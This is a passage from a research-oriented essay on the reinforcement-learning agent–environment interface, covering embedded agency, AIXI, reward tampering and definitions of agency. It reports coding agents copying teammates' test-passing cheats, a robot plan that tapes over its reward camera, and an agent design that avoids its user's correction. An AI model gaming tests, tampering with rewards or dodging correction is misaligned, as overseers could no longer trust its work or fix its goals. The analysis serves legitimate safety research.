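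In terms of the interface, one agent's action became part of another's observation. Each agent was a fixed function from histories to actions, and it acted differently because its history was different. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Testing a model alone therefore shows how it behaves in only some of the situations it will meet in a team.

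Many of the experiments had no live teammate. Vaid placed a cheat from an earlier run in the file, and the agents had no way to tell. They copied this code in all 84 cases when it appeared to be a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared to be their own earlier attempt. But in another experiment, saying that an accepted teammate had written a piece of cheating code made no difference.

Part of the effect comes from what agents learn about the grader. Of 68 agents who worked alone and saw no teammate's code, but read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents with an empty file and no such sentence, 4 cheated. Agents also learn a method that works from seeing a cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents who saw one still cheated. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a single faulty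 test, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

### What dynamics leave out

An MDP for one robot doesn't include the other robot's goals. Suppose the first robot blocks the charger and so collects one more can, while the second runs out of battery and somebody has to rescue it. The first robot's rewards include the extra can but not the rescue. A stochastic game includes rewards for both robots, so a designer can at least ask whether the two are better off overall.

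Knowing others' goals also helps an agent predict what they will do when circumstances change. If the reward for opening the door without the tiger rose from 10 to 100, a rational agent would do best to open a door after a single sound. An observer that understood the other agent's goals could adjust its predictions at once, while one that had only counted how often doors open would have to collect new data. If the other agent's policy is fixed, though, knowing its goals doesn't help us respond once we know the policy.

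Treating another agent as part of the environment's dynamics also obscures the symmetry between the two agents. If two robots each act to increase their own return, each is part of the other's environment. Taking either robot as the agent gives a correct description, but neither description alone represents both as agents. A stochastic game models both as agents in the same way, without taking either one's point of view.

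Two independent learners each assume that the other's policy is fixed, and each makes the other's assumption false by learning. LOLA instead assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without adapting in return. To avoid this, an agent would have to model the other's model of it, and so predict its own behavior.

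## What if the agent is part of the world it acts in?

An agent that predicts its own behavior has to treat itself as part of the world. The textbook's diagram instead shows the agent and environment as separate systems that affect each other only through actions, states and rewards, so nothing in the environment can damage the agent, copy it, or read or edit its program.

Real agents have no such protection. The can-collecting robot's decision software runs on an onboard computer powered by the battery that the software monitors. In the MDP, a flat battery gives the robot a reward of −3, and the same policy continues at the next step. In a real office, a flat battery would also shut down the policy, and the rescuers could install different software before switching the robot back on.

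A designer can fit some of this into an MDP. Destruction can be a state that the robot never leaves and that brings no reward, and reprogramming can be a state in which the robot's choices have no effect. It is harder to represent somebody reading the robot's program. In an MDP, two programs that always choose the same actions earn the same rewards, but an inspector who read the code could reward one and not the other. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, point out that if the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learning agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1.

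### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learning agent, depends completely on this separation. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares such an agent to Alexei, a man playing a video game. Alexei sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and is clever enough to hold every possible game in his mind. He never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't part of the game.

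AIXI chooses its action at step k like this:

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

The maxima are over AIXI's actions from step k to the last step, m, and the sums next to them are over the observations and rewards that might follow. The final sum is over every program q that, given AIXI's actions as input, would output those observations and rewards and all the earlier ones. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much, so AIXI favors simple explanations.

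In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter argues that AIXI is a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI, partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment. He also concedes that AIXI is more a definition than an algorithm. A computer can approximate AIXI's choices more and more closely but can't calculate them exactly.

Every program AIXI considers takes AIXI's actions as input from outside. None of them can describe a world that contains AIXI, because the programs are computable and AIXI isn't. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate.

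This leads to what researchers call the anvil problem. Suppose a robot that reasons like AIXI has watched anvils flatten many objects. It can correctly predict that an anvil would flatten the metal case that holds its computer. But it expects to go on choosing actions afterward, because all its hypotheses continue to take its actions as input. If it expects to earn another 50 units of reward whether or not it drops the anvil on the case, it might drop it just to see what happens, and its actual reward from then on would be zero.

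The robot could learn caution from small injuries, such as a cracked camera that lowers its reward, and this would help with damage it can survive. AIXI's mathematics also allows for an interaction that stops, since some programs stop producing output. But the robot's history contains no action that ended the interaction, so it has little to learn from.

### Moving the agent inside

Orseau and Ring put the agent into the environment in two steps. In the first, the environment stores the agent's code and memory, but a separate machine still runs the code. The agent proposes its own next program, and the environment determines which program actually comes next. In the second step, the environment runs the code too. The agent is then just a pattern of bits in the environment's state, and it gets only as much computing as the environment provides. Its value is

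V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here πₜ is everything the agent consists of at step t, ρ is the probability that the world turns the earlier versions into πₜ, u scores the history, and γₜ is a weight for each step. This looks like the Bellman equation, but it has no actions or observations. The only choice is which first version, π₁, the programmers pick within a limit on its length.

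Their example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent starts as a square patch of cells, and u is 1 as long as a particular pattern in it, its "heart", survives. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting patch whose heart should last longest, and it may need to detect and avoid gliders. The heart may drift out of its original square, so the boundary between agent and environment can blur soon after the start.

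This framework makes it possible to ask what it means for an agent to die, or what process produced it. Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, complain that the usual picture leaves out such questions because it assumes from the start that the agent is distinct from its environment. But the framework gives little guidance on how to build anything. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard objects that it gives no way to calculate ρ, which stands for the universe we live in, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau and Ring themselves write that we know very little about ρ.

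### What would have happened otherwise?

Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contrast Alexei with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. They divide her difficulties into four connected problems:

| Problem | Why it arises |
|---|---|
| decision theory | Emmy's choice is one more fact about the world, so it is unclear what choosing differently would mean. |
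| embedded world-models | Emmy is smaller than the world, so no exact model of it fits inside her. |
| robust delegation | Emmy can improve herself or build a successor, and has to trust something more capable than she is to keep her goals. |
| subsystem alignment | Emmy consists of parts, and some of them may work toward goals of their own. |

The second problem is a version of the big world hypothesis. The first is more fundamental to the definition of an agent, because an MDP assumes an answer to it. The can-collecting robot's table has a row for searching on a low battery, even if the robot never does that. A robot inside the world isn't given such a table. If it knows that it always follows the careful policy, it assigns zero probability to searching on a low battery. The probability of a rescue given a search is the probability of both divided by the probability of a search, so here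 it is 0/0, which is undefined.

A robot that occasionally acts at random would avoid the zero, but it would learn what happens when it searches by accident. That may not be what happens when it searches on purpose, especially if others can predict its decisions.

Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by logical proof can go wrong in a stranger way. The agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its payoff is the value of the bill it takes. Its program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

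Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If a proof of it existed, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in standard logic an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem (1955), if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement. So a proof exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

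### Agents that predict themselves

Wyeth and Hutter tested the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Their "joint AIXI" considers programs that generate the whole record, so it has to predict its own actions too. They gave it a very simple environment, in which the agent sends 0 or 1 and gets the same digit back as its reward. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI assigns to the correct rewards shrinks toward zero, while ordinary AIXI's probability always stays above a fixed positive number. This happens because the actions affect how much weight joint AIXI gives each program, and none of its programs can generate those action sequences.

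Joint AIXI's probabilities add up to less than 1 because some programs stop. They also found that rescaling these probabilities to add up to 1 at every step partly repairs the problem, since joint AIXI then eventually learns to predict any computable environment that involves no chance. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether this extends to random environments. They don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome sequences itself, so its failure may be rare in practice.

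In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose hypotheses each describe a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent's predictions of itself and of others converge to the truth, provided it gives the real universe some probability from the start, a condition called a grain of truth. Several such agents settle close to an equilibrium in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices relate to the others'.

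The condition is hard to meet because the real universe contains agents that also make predictions. Meulemans and colleagues meet it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the same device. This ends the regress that occurs in LOLA, where each agent has to model the other's model of it. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of the approach because a computer can approximate such an oracle with steadily improving guesses, but they consider its need for unlimited computation a serious limitation.

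Agents that predict themselves may also act differently. Suppose two copies of one program play the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section (−1 each if both cooperate, −2 each if both defect, 0 and −3 if only one defects). If a player believes that its twin will make the same choice with probability c, its expected rewards are

cooperate: −c − 3(1 − c) = 2c − 3

defect: −2c

Cooperating is better when c is above 0.75. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats one's own choice as evidence about the twin's. According to causal decision theory, the choice doesn't affect the twin, so defecting gains 1 whatever the twin does. A designer who makes the twin a fixed part of the environment has already accepted the causal view. Meulemans and colleagues accept the evidential view and prove that a preference for simple universes supports it. A universe with two copies of one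 program takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated programs, so their ideal agent expects some similarity between itself and its surroundings.

### A reward within reach

The textbook places reward outside the agent so that the agent can't change it arbitrarily. But in a physical system, anything outside the agent is somewhere in the world, and the agent's actions may reach it.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagine a "delusion box" between the environment and the agent, which can replace any incoming signal with one that the agent chooses. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having such a box, and suppose that rewards range from 0 to 1. Programming the box to send a constant 1 is worth at least P per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), where r̄ is the average reward from doing the task in a world that has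 the box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be two-thirds sure that the box exists if the task gives a reward of 0.5, and about 91% sure if the reward is 0.9, so doing well at the task delays the problem but doesn't prevent it.

Ring and Orseau argue, more informally, that agents that seek a goal or try to predict their observations would also use the box, but that an agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because it learns nothing from signals it wrote itself. They also consider a world that can change the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, a reinforcement learning agent there acts just like one whose only aim is to survive. The box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent can lose reward only by losing its program.

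Altering the signal can win even when the false signal pays no more than honest work. Suppose the can-collecting robot's rewards come from a camera that watches its bin. The robot can spend one step, for no reward, taping a picture over the lens. From then on, the camera reports two cans on every step, the same as a search on a full battery. With γ = 0.9 and a full battery at the start, the plans compare like this:

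| Plan | Expected return | Part that comes from real cans |
|---|---|---|
| careful policy forever | 16.95 | 16.95 |
| tape the picture at once | 18 | 0 |
| search until the battery first runs low, then tape the picture | 18.71 | 7.14 |

The third plan is the best possible one. The robot does its job for about five steps, until its battery first runs low, and then covers the camera instead of going to the charger. Covering the camera and recharging each take one step without reward, but a recharged robot has to keep recharging, while the false signal never runs out. The plan is best for any discount factor above 0.5. The original MDP leaves out this plan because its only actions are searching, waiting and recharging, though the robot's arm could handle tape.

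### Tracing the arrows

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues analyze such cases in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) using causal influence diagrams, which have a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from its actions through that thing to its rewards. In the robot's case, one path goes through the cans in the bin and another through the camera's view of them. The owner wants the robot to use only the first. The diagrams can rule out a reason to tamper with something, but they can't establish that the agent has one.

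Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the program that computes the reward from tampering with that program's input. To study the first kind, they use a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward program mistakenly rewards rocks. The user corrects it if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the settings itself by stepping on certain squares. Different designs lead to different behavior:

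| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| whatever reward arrives | makes both rocks and diamonds pay, then collects both |
| reward by its present program, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behavior | avoids the user and collects rocks |
| reward by its present program, planning as if the program will never change | doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
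| what the user really wants, which it has to learn | goes to the user first, then collects diamonds |

The second design protects the reward program from interference, including correction by the user. The third and fourth designs avoid this problem under certain assumptions, such as that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions.

None of this stops the robot from taping a picture over its camera, because the rule still counts the cans in the picture even when the picture is false. To prevent this kind of tampering, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's proposal to calculate reward from the agent's beliefs about the world. A robot that had covered its camera would still believe that the bin was empty. The proposal requires an accurate model of the world, but Hibbard replies in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that agents with inaccurate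 models will fail in simpler ways first, as a person would who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Under these remedies, the agent judges outcomes itself instead of receiving the judgment as a signal, much as Murphy's agent computes its own reward. The remedies don't ensure that it judges correctly. Demski and Garrabrant also warn that an agent whose goal is to satisfy people might change what people want, for instance by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug.

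The argument for tampering applies best to agents that plan by predicting their reward signal, as MuZero does. By Turner's argument, a robot trained with policy gradients would use the tape only if it had tried something similar in training.

Everitt and colleagues wrote that the agents of their time mostly could not tamper seriously with their rewards. Today's programming agents can often run, and sometimes edit, the tests that score them. In Vaid's experiments, as with the delusion box, what the agents knew about their scoring strongly affected how often they cheated. Those agents did not alter the tests, so Everitt and colleagues would call their cheating reward gaming rather than reward tampering.

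### The separation as an idealization

Defenders of the interface can reply that every science simplifies. Astronomers can calculate the Earth's orbit as if the Sun stood still. The Earth does pull on the Sun, but the Sun is about 330,000 times heavier, so the error is tiny. For two stars of similar mass, the same assumption gives the wrong orbits.

A chess program's processor warms the room, but this doesn't affect the game. Orseau remarks in MIRI's interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that people who build robots know well that an agent's program is part of the world. They use the interface anyway, and Orseau and Ring grant that it has been quite successful as a working hypothesis. Wyeth and Hutter think the technical trouble with joint AIXI shows that Hutter had good reason to separate agent and environment.

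By the same standard, the separation fails when the world substantially affects the agent through something other than its observations. This happens when someone can rewrite the agent's program or inspect it before deciding how to treat the agent, when copies of the agent are acting nearby, or when the agent can access the source of its reward.

The comparison with astronomy has two weaknesses. Astronomers can calculate the size of their error because they have a more complete theory in which the Sun moves, but nobody has a comparable theory of embedded agents that a computer could run. Also, an agent that gets better at maximizing reward gets better at finding the places where the separation fails, and astronomy has no equivalent of this. For this reason, Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to keep working as agents become more capable.

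They keep the interface, however, and add the reward program to the MDP's state, where actions can change it. The designer then has to specify which part of the state is the reward program and what counts as interfering with it, because an ordinary MDP doesn't distinguish the tape over the camera from any other object in the office.

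## Does the interface tell agents from things that are not agents?

Anything with inputs and outputs fits the most general definition of an agent, the function λ from histories to probabilities of actions. A thermostat fits, with temperature readings as its observations and "heat" and "off" as its actions. A broken thermostat that always sends "heat" also fits, because a function may ignore its input. So does a rock on a hillside, once somebody lists "stay" and "roll" as its possible actions. The definition requires at least two possible actions, but the rock never has to roll.

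This isn't a problem for an engineer, who already knows which program is supposed to learn, but it matters to anyone trying to find out whether an unfamiliar system is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason for wanting to know: a system that competently pursues a goal can be dangerous in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

### A goal for any behavior

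In the textbook, an agent is more than a function because it tries to increase a return. But requiring a reward excludes nothing, because an observer can always supply one. If every reward is zero, every policy has a return of zero, so the rock does as well by staying put as by doing anything else.

A large set of rewards can make the same behavior optimal, and the zero reward is the extreme case. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called this degeneracy and identified it as the main difficulty of inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out a reward from observed behavior. Suppose an observer has watched the can-collecting robot follow the careful policy for years and knows everything about its MDP except the penalty for a rescue. The careful policy is best for any penalty above about 0.7, so the observer can't tell whether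 the designer set the penalty at 3 or at 1,000.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that most favors the observed policy over the alternatives. For the rock, this method would yield a strong preference for staying where it is. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed how to avoid degeneracy for agents that take better actions more often but not always. An observer can infer how much such an agent would lose by taking an inferior action from how rarely it takes that action. The observer still has to watch the agent with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

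These methods also need an assumption about how good the agent is at getting what it wants. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that preferring simple explanations isn't enough to settle such cases. All of these methods also assume there is a goal to find, and we don't know whether the rock has one.

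### Four conditions and four choices

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that measuring a system's agency requires first making some choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's definition in *Defining Agency* (2009), under which an agent is an individual distinct from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by goals or norms. Abel and his coauthors split the last condition into having a goal and adapting behavior to it, for a total of four conditions.

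The boundary is the easiest condition to doubt. Jiang showed that value functions can depend on where we draw it, and Bohr's stick can count as part of the hand or part of the room. Abel and colleagues grant that this condition may differ in kind from the others. Moving the boundary changes which system we are asking about, so a different answer is unsurprising. They therefore argue that the other conditions are relative as well.

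A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. One way to make this distinction precise is with a causal model, which lists variables and shows which ones affect which. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse moves left or right, which affects its position, which in turn affects whether it gets some cheese. Applied to all three variables, their method identifies the mouse as an agent that moves to get cheese. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse seems to value being in a certain square for its own sake. If the model also leaves out the position, the method finds no agent.

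The goal is relative because any behavior fits some goal. The rock's behavior, for example, fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To dismiss that goal as meaningless, an observer needs a principle that separates meaningful goals from the rest, and the rock's behavior doesn't provide one.

The claim that adaptation is relative has the strongest formal support. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. In a 2023 paper on continual learning, Abel and colleagues made this precise by proving that any agent in any environment behaves as if it were switching between the members of a set of other agents, and that infinitely many such sets exist. Whether a system has changed its behavior therefore depends on the set chosen, as it did for the one-bit robot that searched the kitchen or the lobby.

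The theorem also applies to the rock. One possible rule is to stay still on even-numbered steps and roll on odd ones, and a second is to do the opposite. A rock that never moves follows the first rule on even steps and the second on odd steps. Relative to this pair of rules, it switches forever, so it counts as a continual learner.

| Condition | What an observer has to choose | Support for the claim that it is relative |
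|---|---|---|
| boundary | where the system ends | Jiang's proofs about value functions |
| source of action | which variables the causal model contains | examples from Kenton and colleagues |
| goal | what makes a goal meaningful | the zero reward fits any behavior; the rest is philosophical argument |
| adaptation | which changes in behavior count | the 2023 theorem |

Abel and colleagues describe their arguments as "purely philosophical" and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. The four claims also differ in strength. The one about sources of action holds only that two plausible models disagree in some cases. The arguments therefore give good reason to think that an observer has to choose a frame before judging whether a system is an agent, but they don't show that the judgment changes between reasonable frames for every system. A person crossing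 a road, for example, would probably count as an agent under any sensible frame.

### Can a system choose its own frame?

Speed is also relative to a frame, since a passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the ground. This doesn't make speed a matter of taste, because physicists state the frame and have formulas for converting speeds between frames. Agency has no such formulas yet, but some frames are plainly worse than others. The pair of rules under which a rock counts as a learner is one of the worse ones, because describing the rock that way takes more words than saying that it stays put, without predicting anything more.

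Barandiaran and his coauthors would object at an earlier step, because Abel and colleagues borrow their conditions but drop the requirement that the system itself define its boundary and norms. Barandiaran and his coauthors argue that if an observer draws the boundary, the observer must be an individual too, and if a second observer has to establish that, the explanation never ends. In their view, an organism defines its own boundary. A bacterium's chemical reactions build its membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that keep the reactions going. Each process depends on others in the network and would die out without them. This network is the individual, and whatever keeps it going is good for it, so the network also defines its own norms.

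Their table of examples shows how the three conditions work together:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Follows its own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gas in a container | no | no | no | no |
| person with Parkinson's tremors (the tremors only) | yes | yes | no | no |
| kitten that its mother is warming | yes | no | yes | no |
| bacterium swimming toward food | yes | yes | yes | yes |

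A thermostat would fail the first and third conditions, because people build it, repair it and set its temperature. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) still grounds agency in self-maintaining organization, from the first protocells to human beings. *A Matter of Time* (2026) likewise doesn't count a goal assigned from outside as goal-directedness, which rules out the thermostat. It also doesn't count merely moving toward equilibrium, which rules out a rolling rock.

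This is the best argument against arbitrary frames, but an observer still has to choose which system the question is about, because Barandiaran and colleagues accept that one body can contain several self-maintaining networks, such as its metabolism, its immune system and its habits. The regress would be a problem if being an agent consisted in being classified as one, but an observer can classify a system without first being classified, just as a person can measure a table without first being measured.

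Under this definition, AlphaGo wouldn't count as an agent, because winning at Go does nothing to keep the program in existence. Barandiaran and his coauthors allow for agents that aren't alive, but to qualify, most reinforcement learning programs would need a much closer connection between what they do and whether they survive. There is also a practical difficulty, which *A Matter of Time* attributes to DiFrisco and Gawne (2025). If agency is to be more than a metaphor in experimental biology, biologists need criteria they can measure in a lab.

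### Choosing the frame that predicts best

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to decide what counts as an agent that doesn't depend on how the system is built. An observer can predict a thing from its physics (the physical stance), from what it was designed to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). On Dennett's view, it makes sense to call something an agent when the intentional stance is a useful way to predict it. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. The intentional stance is useful for a chess program, because predicting that it will take an undefended queen is much easier than calculating every step in its processor.

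Usefulness depends on who is predicting. A being that could do the physics instantly would never need to mention beliefs. Dennett replied that it would still miss something real. It could predict every movement a stockbroker made to place an order, but it wouldn't notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order.

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. Their method compares two kinds of explanation for a record of behavior. A device is a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is something that acts to achieve a goal, with occasional mistakes. If both are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

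P(agent | behavior) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Here M_g is the probability of the behavior averaged over all the goals and error rates the observer considers, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the devices.

The test used a triangle that moves around a grid containing four colored balloons, which are the possible goals. A device picks the triangle's next move from what is directly in front of it and which way it last moved. There are 24 such situations and four moves, so there are over 100 trillion rules that assign one fixed move to each situation.

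Suppose the triangle moves up ten times in a row over empty floor, and up is always the one best move toward the magenta balloon and never toward the others. Going for magenta has a prior probability of 1/4. Averaged over all error rates, the probability of ten correct moves out of ten is 1/11, so M_g is about 1/44. For the devices, the same formulas give M_d = 1/286, because a device could have taken any of four actions in that situation. The probability that the triangle is an agent is therefore about 0.87.

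In one test case, a triangle took the fastest route to the magenta balloon, and its moves were about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its moves were hundreds of millions of times as likely under the device description. A triangle moving at random had a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither description fit it well.

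The method still needs a frame, and the frame can determine the result. If the observer in the worked example had considered 40 possible goals instead of four, M_g would have been about 1/440 and the probability of an agent only 0.39. The researchers found a similar effect when the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward another. If agents must keep one goal, the device description is about a trillion times as likely. If they may occasionally change goals, the agent description is favored by an even larger factor. The method does make these choices explicit, so other people can question them.

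A thermostat is a borderline case. Dennett regarded it as the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. Orseau and colleagues explain that the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A thermostat has only two possible outputs, so there is little behavior for a goal to summarize. Kenton and colleagues make this objection and add the more serious one that the calculation uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything could, even though nothing about the rock is aimed at stopping water.

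Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize MacDermott and colleagues' more recent measure, which also scores a system by how well a goal predicts its behavior. Their strongest objection is that the same behavior can fit several goals, described more or less finely. A mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same moves. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be an objective measure and only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right for a single maze. But if somebody replaced the cheese with bread, the three goals would no longer all predict the same moves, so some of the ambiguity comes from watching without interfering. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition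 for Detecting Agency* (2026) goes further, holding that inferring agency from outward behavior alone is circular, so an investigator has to examine the mechanisms inside.

### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues propose defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is on the left 90% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will choose left. The mouse would also switch to left if the cheese stayed mostly on the right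 but the ice became so slippery that it usually slid the wrong way.

A second test distinguishes what the mouse values from what is only a means to it. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, so its position was only a means to the cheese.

Imagine a thermostat set to 20° in a room at 17°, where somebody has replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room when it receives the signal "heat". The thermostat sends "heat", the room falls to 16°, and the thermostat keeps sending "heat" however cold the room gets, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the machine, they would have wired the thermostat the other way around. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent. The second test applies to the designers too. If nobody were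 ever going to be in the building, they would have no reason to care how the heater worked, which suggests that their goal was people's comfort and that temperature was a means to it.

The criterion classifies the other cases reasonably. A wider pipe wouldn't change the rock, so the rock isn't an agent, but a plumber looking for a rock of the right size would have picked a bigger one. A thermostat that tried both signals every morning and kept whichever warmed the room would count as an agent on its own. The criterion also rules out the trick that made a rock into a learner, because it counts only changes in behavior that respond to a change in what the system's actions do.

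Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies decisions, goals and agents, but only under demanding assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to change each part of the system in a way the agents can learn about. When a person and a helper robot share one goal, which violates another assumption, the procedure counts them as a single agent. The result also depends on which variables are in the model, as in the missing cheese example. Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that an experimenter knows how to measure and set. This gives a reason to reject some frames, such as one in which a rock wants to pass for a rock, because nobody knows how to set that desire.

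Frames can differ in detail without contradicting each other. The pole-balancing system of 1983 had one part that chose the pushes and another, the critic, that predicted failure. In a similar system, Kenton and his coauthors find two agents, one that follows the critic's advice and one that tries to make that advice accurate. A coarser model of the same system has a single agent that pursues reward, and they regard both models as accurate. The two verdicts on the thermostat are compatible in the same way, because one is about the device alone and the other is about the device and its designers.

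*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on this criterion but makes agency a matter of degree. A system needs to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. By this standard, a thermostat meets only the first condition, a robotic gripper that adjusts its grasp after failures meets all three, and a human meets them in a more sophisticated form. The paper doesn't require a system to choose its own goals, so it accepts robots that Barandiaran and his coauthors would call agents only in a borrowed sense.

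Under this criterion, Kenton and colleagues count a training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produces. This is awkward for reinforcement learning, because much of the formal literature treats agents and policies as the same thing. If somebody rewired the can-collecting robot's charger so that it drained the battery, a training process would find a new policy, but the frozen careful policy would keep sending the robot back to the charger. Some frozen policies do meet the criterion. Suppose a robot's fixed rule is to try the other room whenever it finds no cans. If somebody swaps the commands for "kitchen" and "lobby", the rule will soon lead the robot to send the other command.

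## Is a pretrained next-token predictor an agent?

A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a huge number of documents to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Companies usually train it further before they release it, which the next section covers.

A pretrained model takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. This is very close to λ, the function from histories to action probabilities that much of the formal literature calls an agent. But λ outputs actions, and the next token could instead be something that happens to the model, as a change in the battery happens to the can-collecting robot. Whether the next token is the model's action depends on whether the model is being trained or used to generate text.

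### In training, predictions have no consequences

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The cat sat on the mat." The model receives "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 0.3. Its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true token, is −log₂ 0.3, or about 1.74 bits. The training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce this loss. Next, the model predicts what follows "The cat sat on the mat". Even if it had given "sofa" a probability of 0.99, its next input would have ended in "mat", because the input comes from the document and not from the model's predictions. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

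We can fit this into the interface by calling the text so far the observation, the list of probabilities the action, and minus the log loss the reward. But then the action drops out of the dynamics:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s)

Much of the theory in the earlier sections isn't needed here. The model's predictions can't affect later rewards, so there is no credit-assignment problem. The discount factor, which could change the can-collecting robot's best action, doesn't change the model's best prediction.

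The model's internal calculations are a partial exception. A modern network can reuse its earlier calculations at later steps, so training shapes what it computes at "cat" partly to help it predict "mat". But later steps don't use the probabilities it outputs at "cat".

### In generation, nobody keeps score

To write text, a program picks one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text so far (the context), and runs the model again. If the program picks "sofa", the next input ends in "sofa". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes this loop, which researchers call autoregressive sampling.

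*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) maps text generation onto the interface in the usual way, with the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy. Text from a user can also enter the context, but when the model writes alone, the environment only returns what the model wrote.

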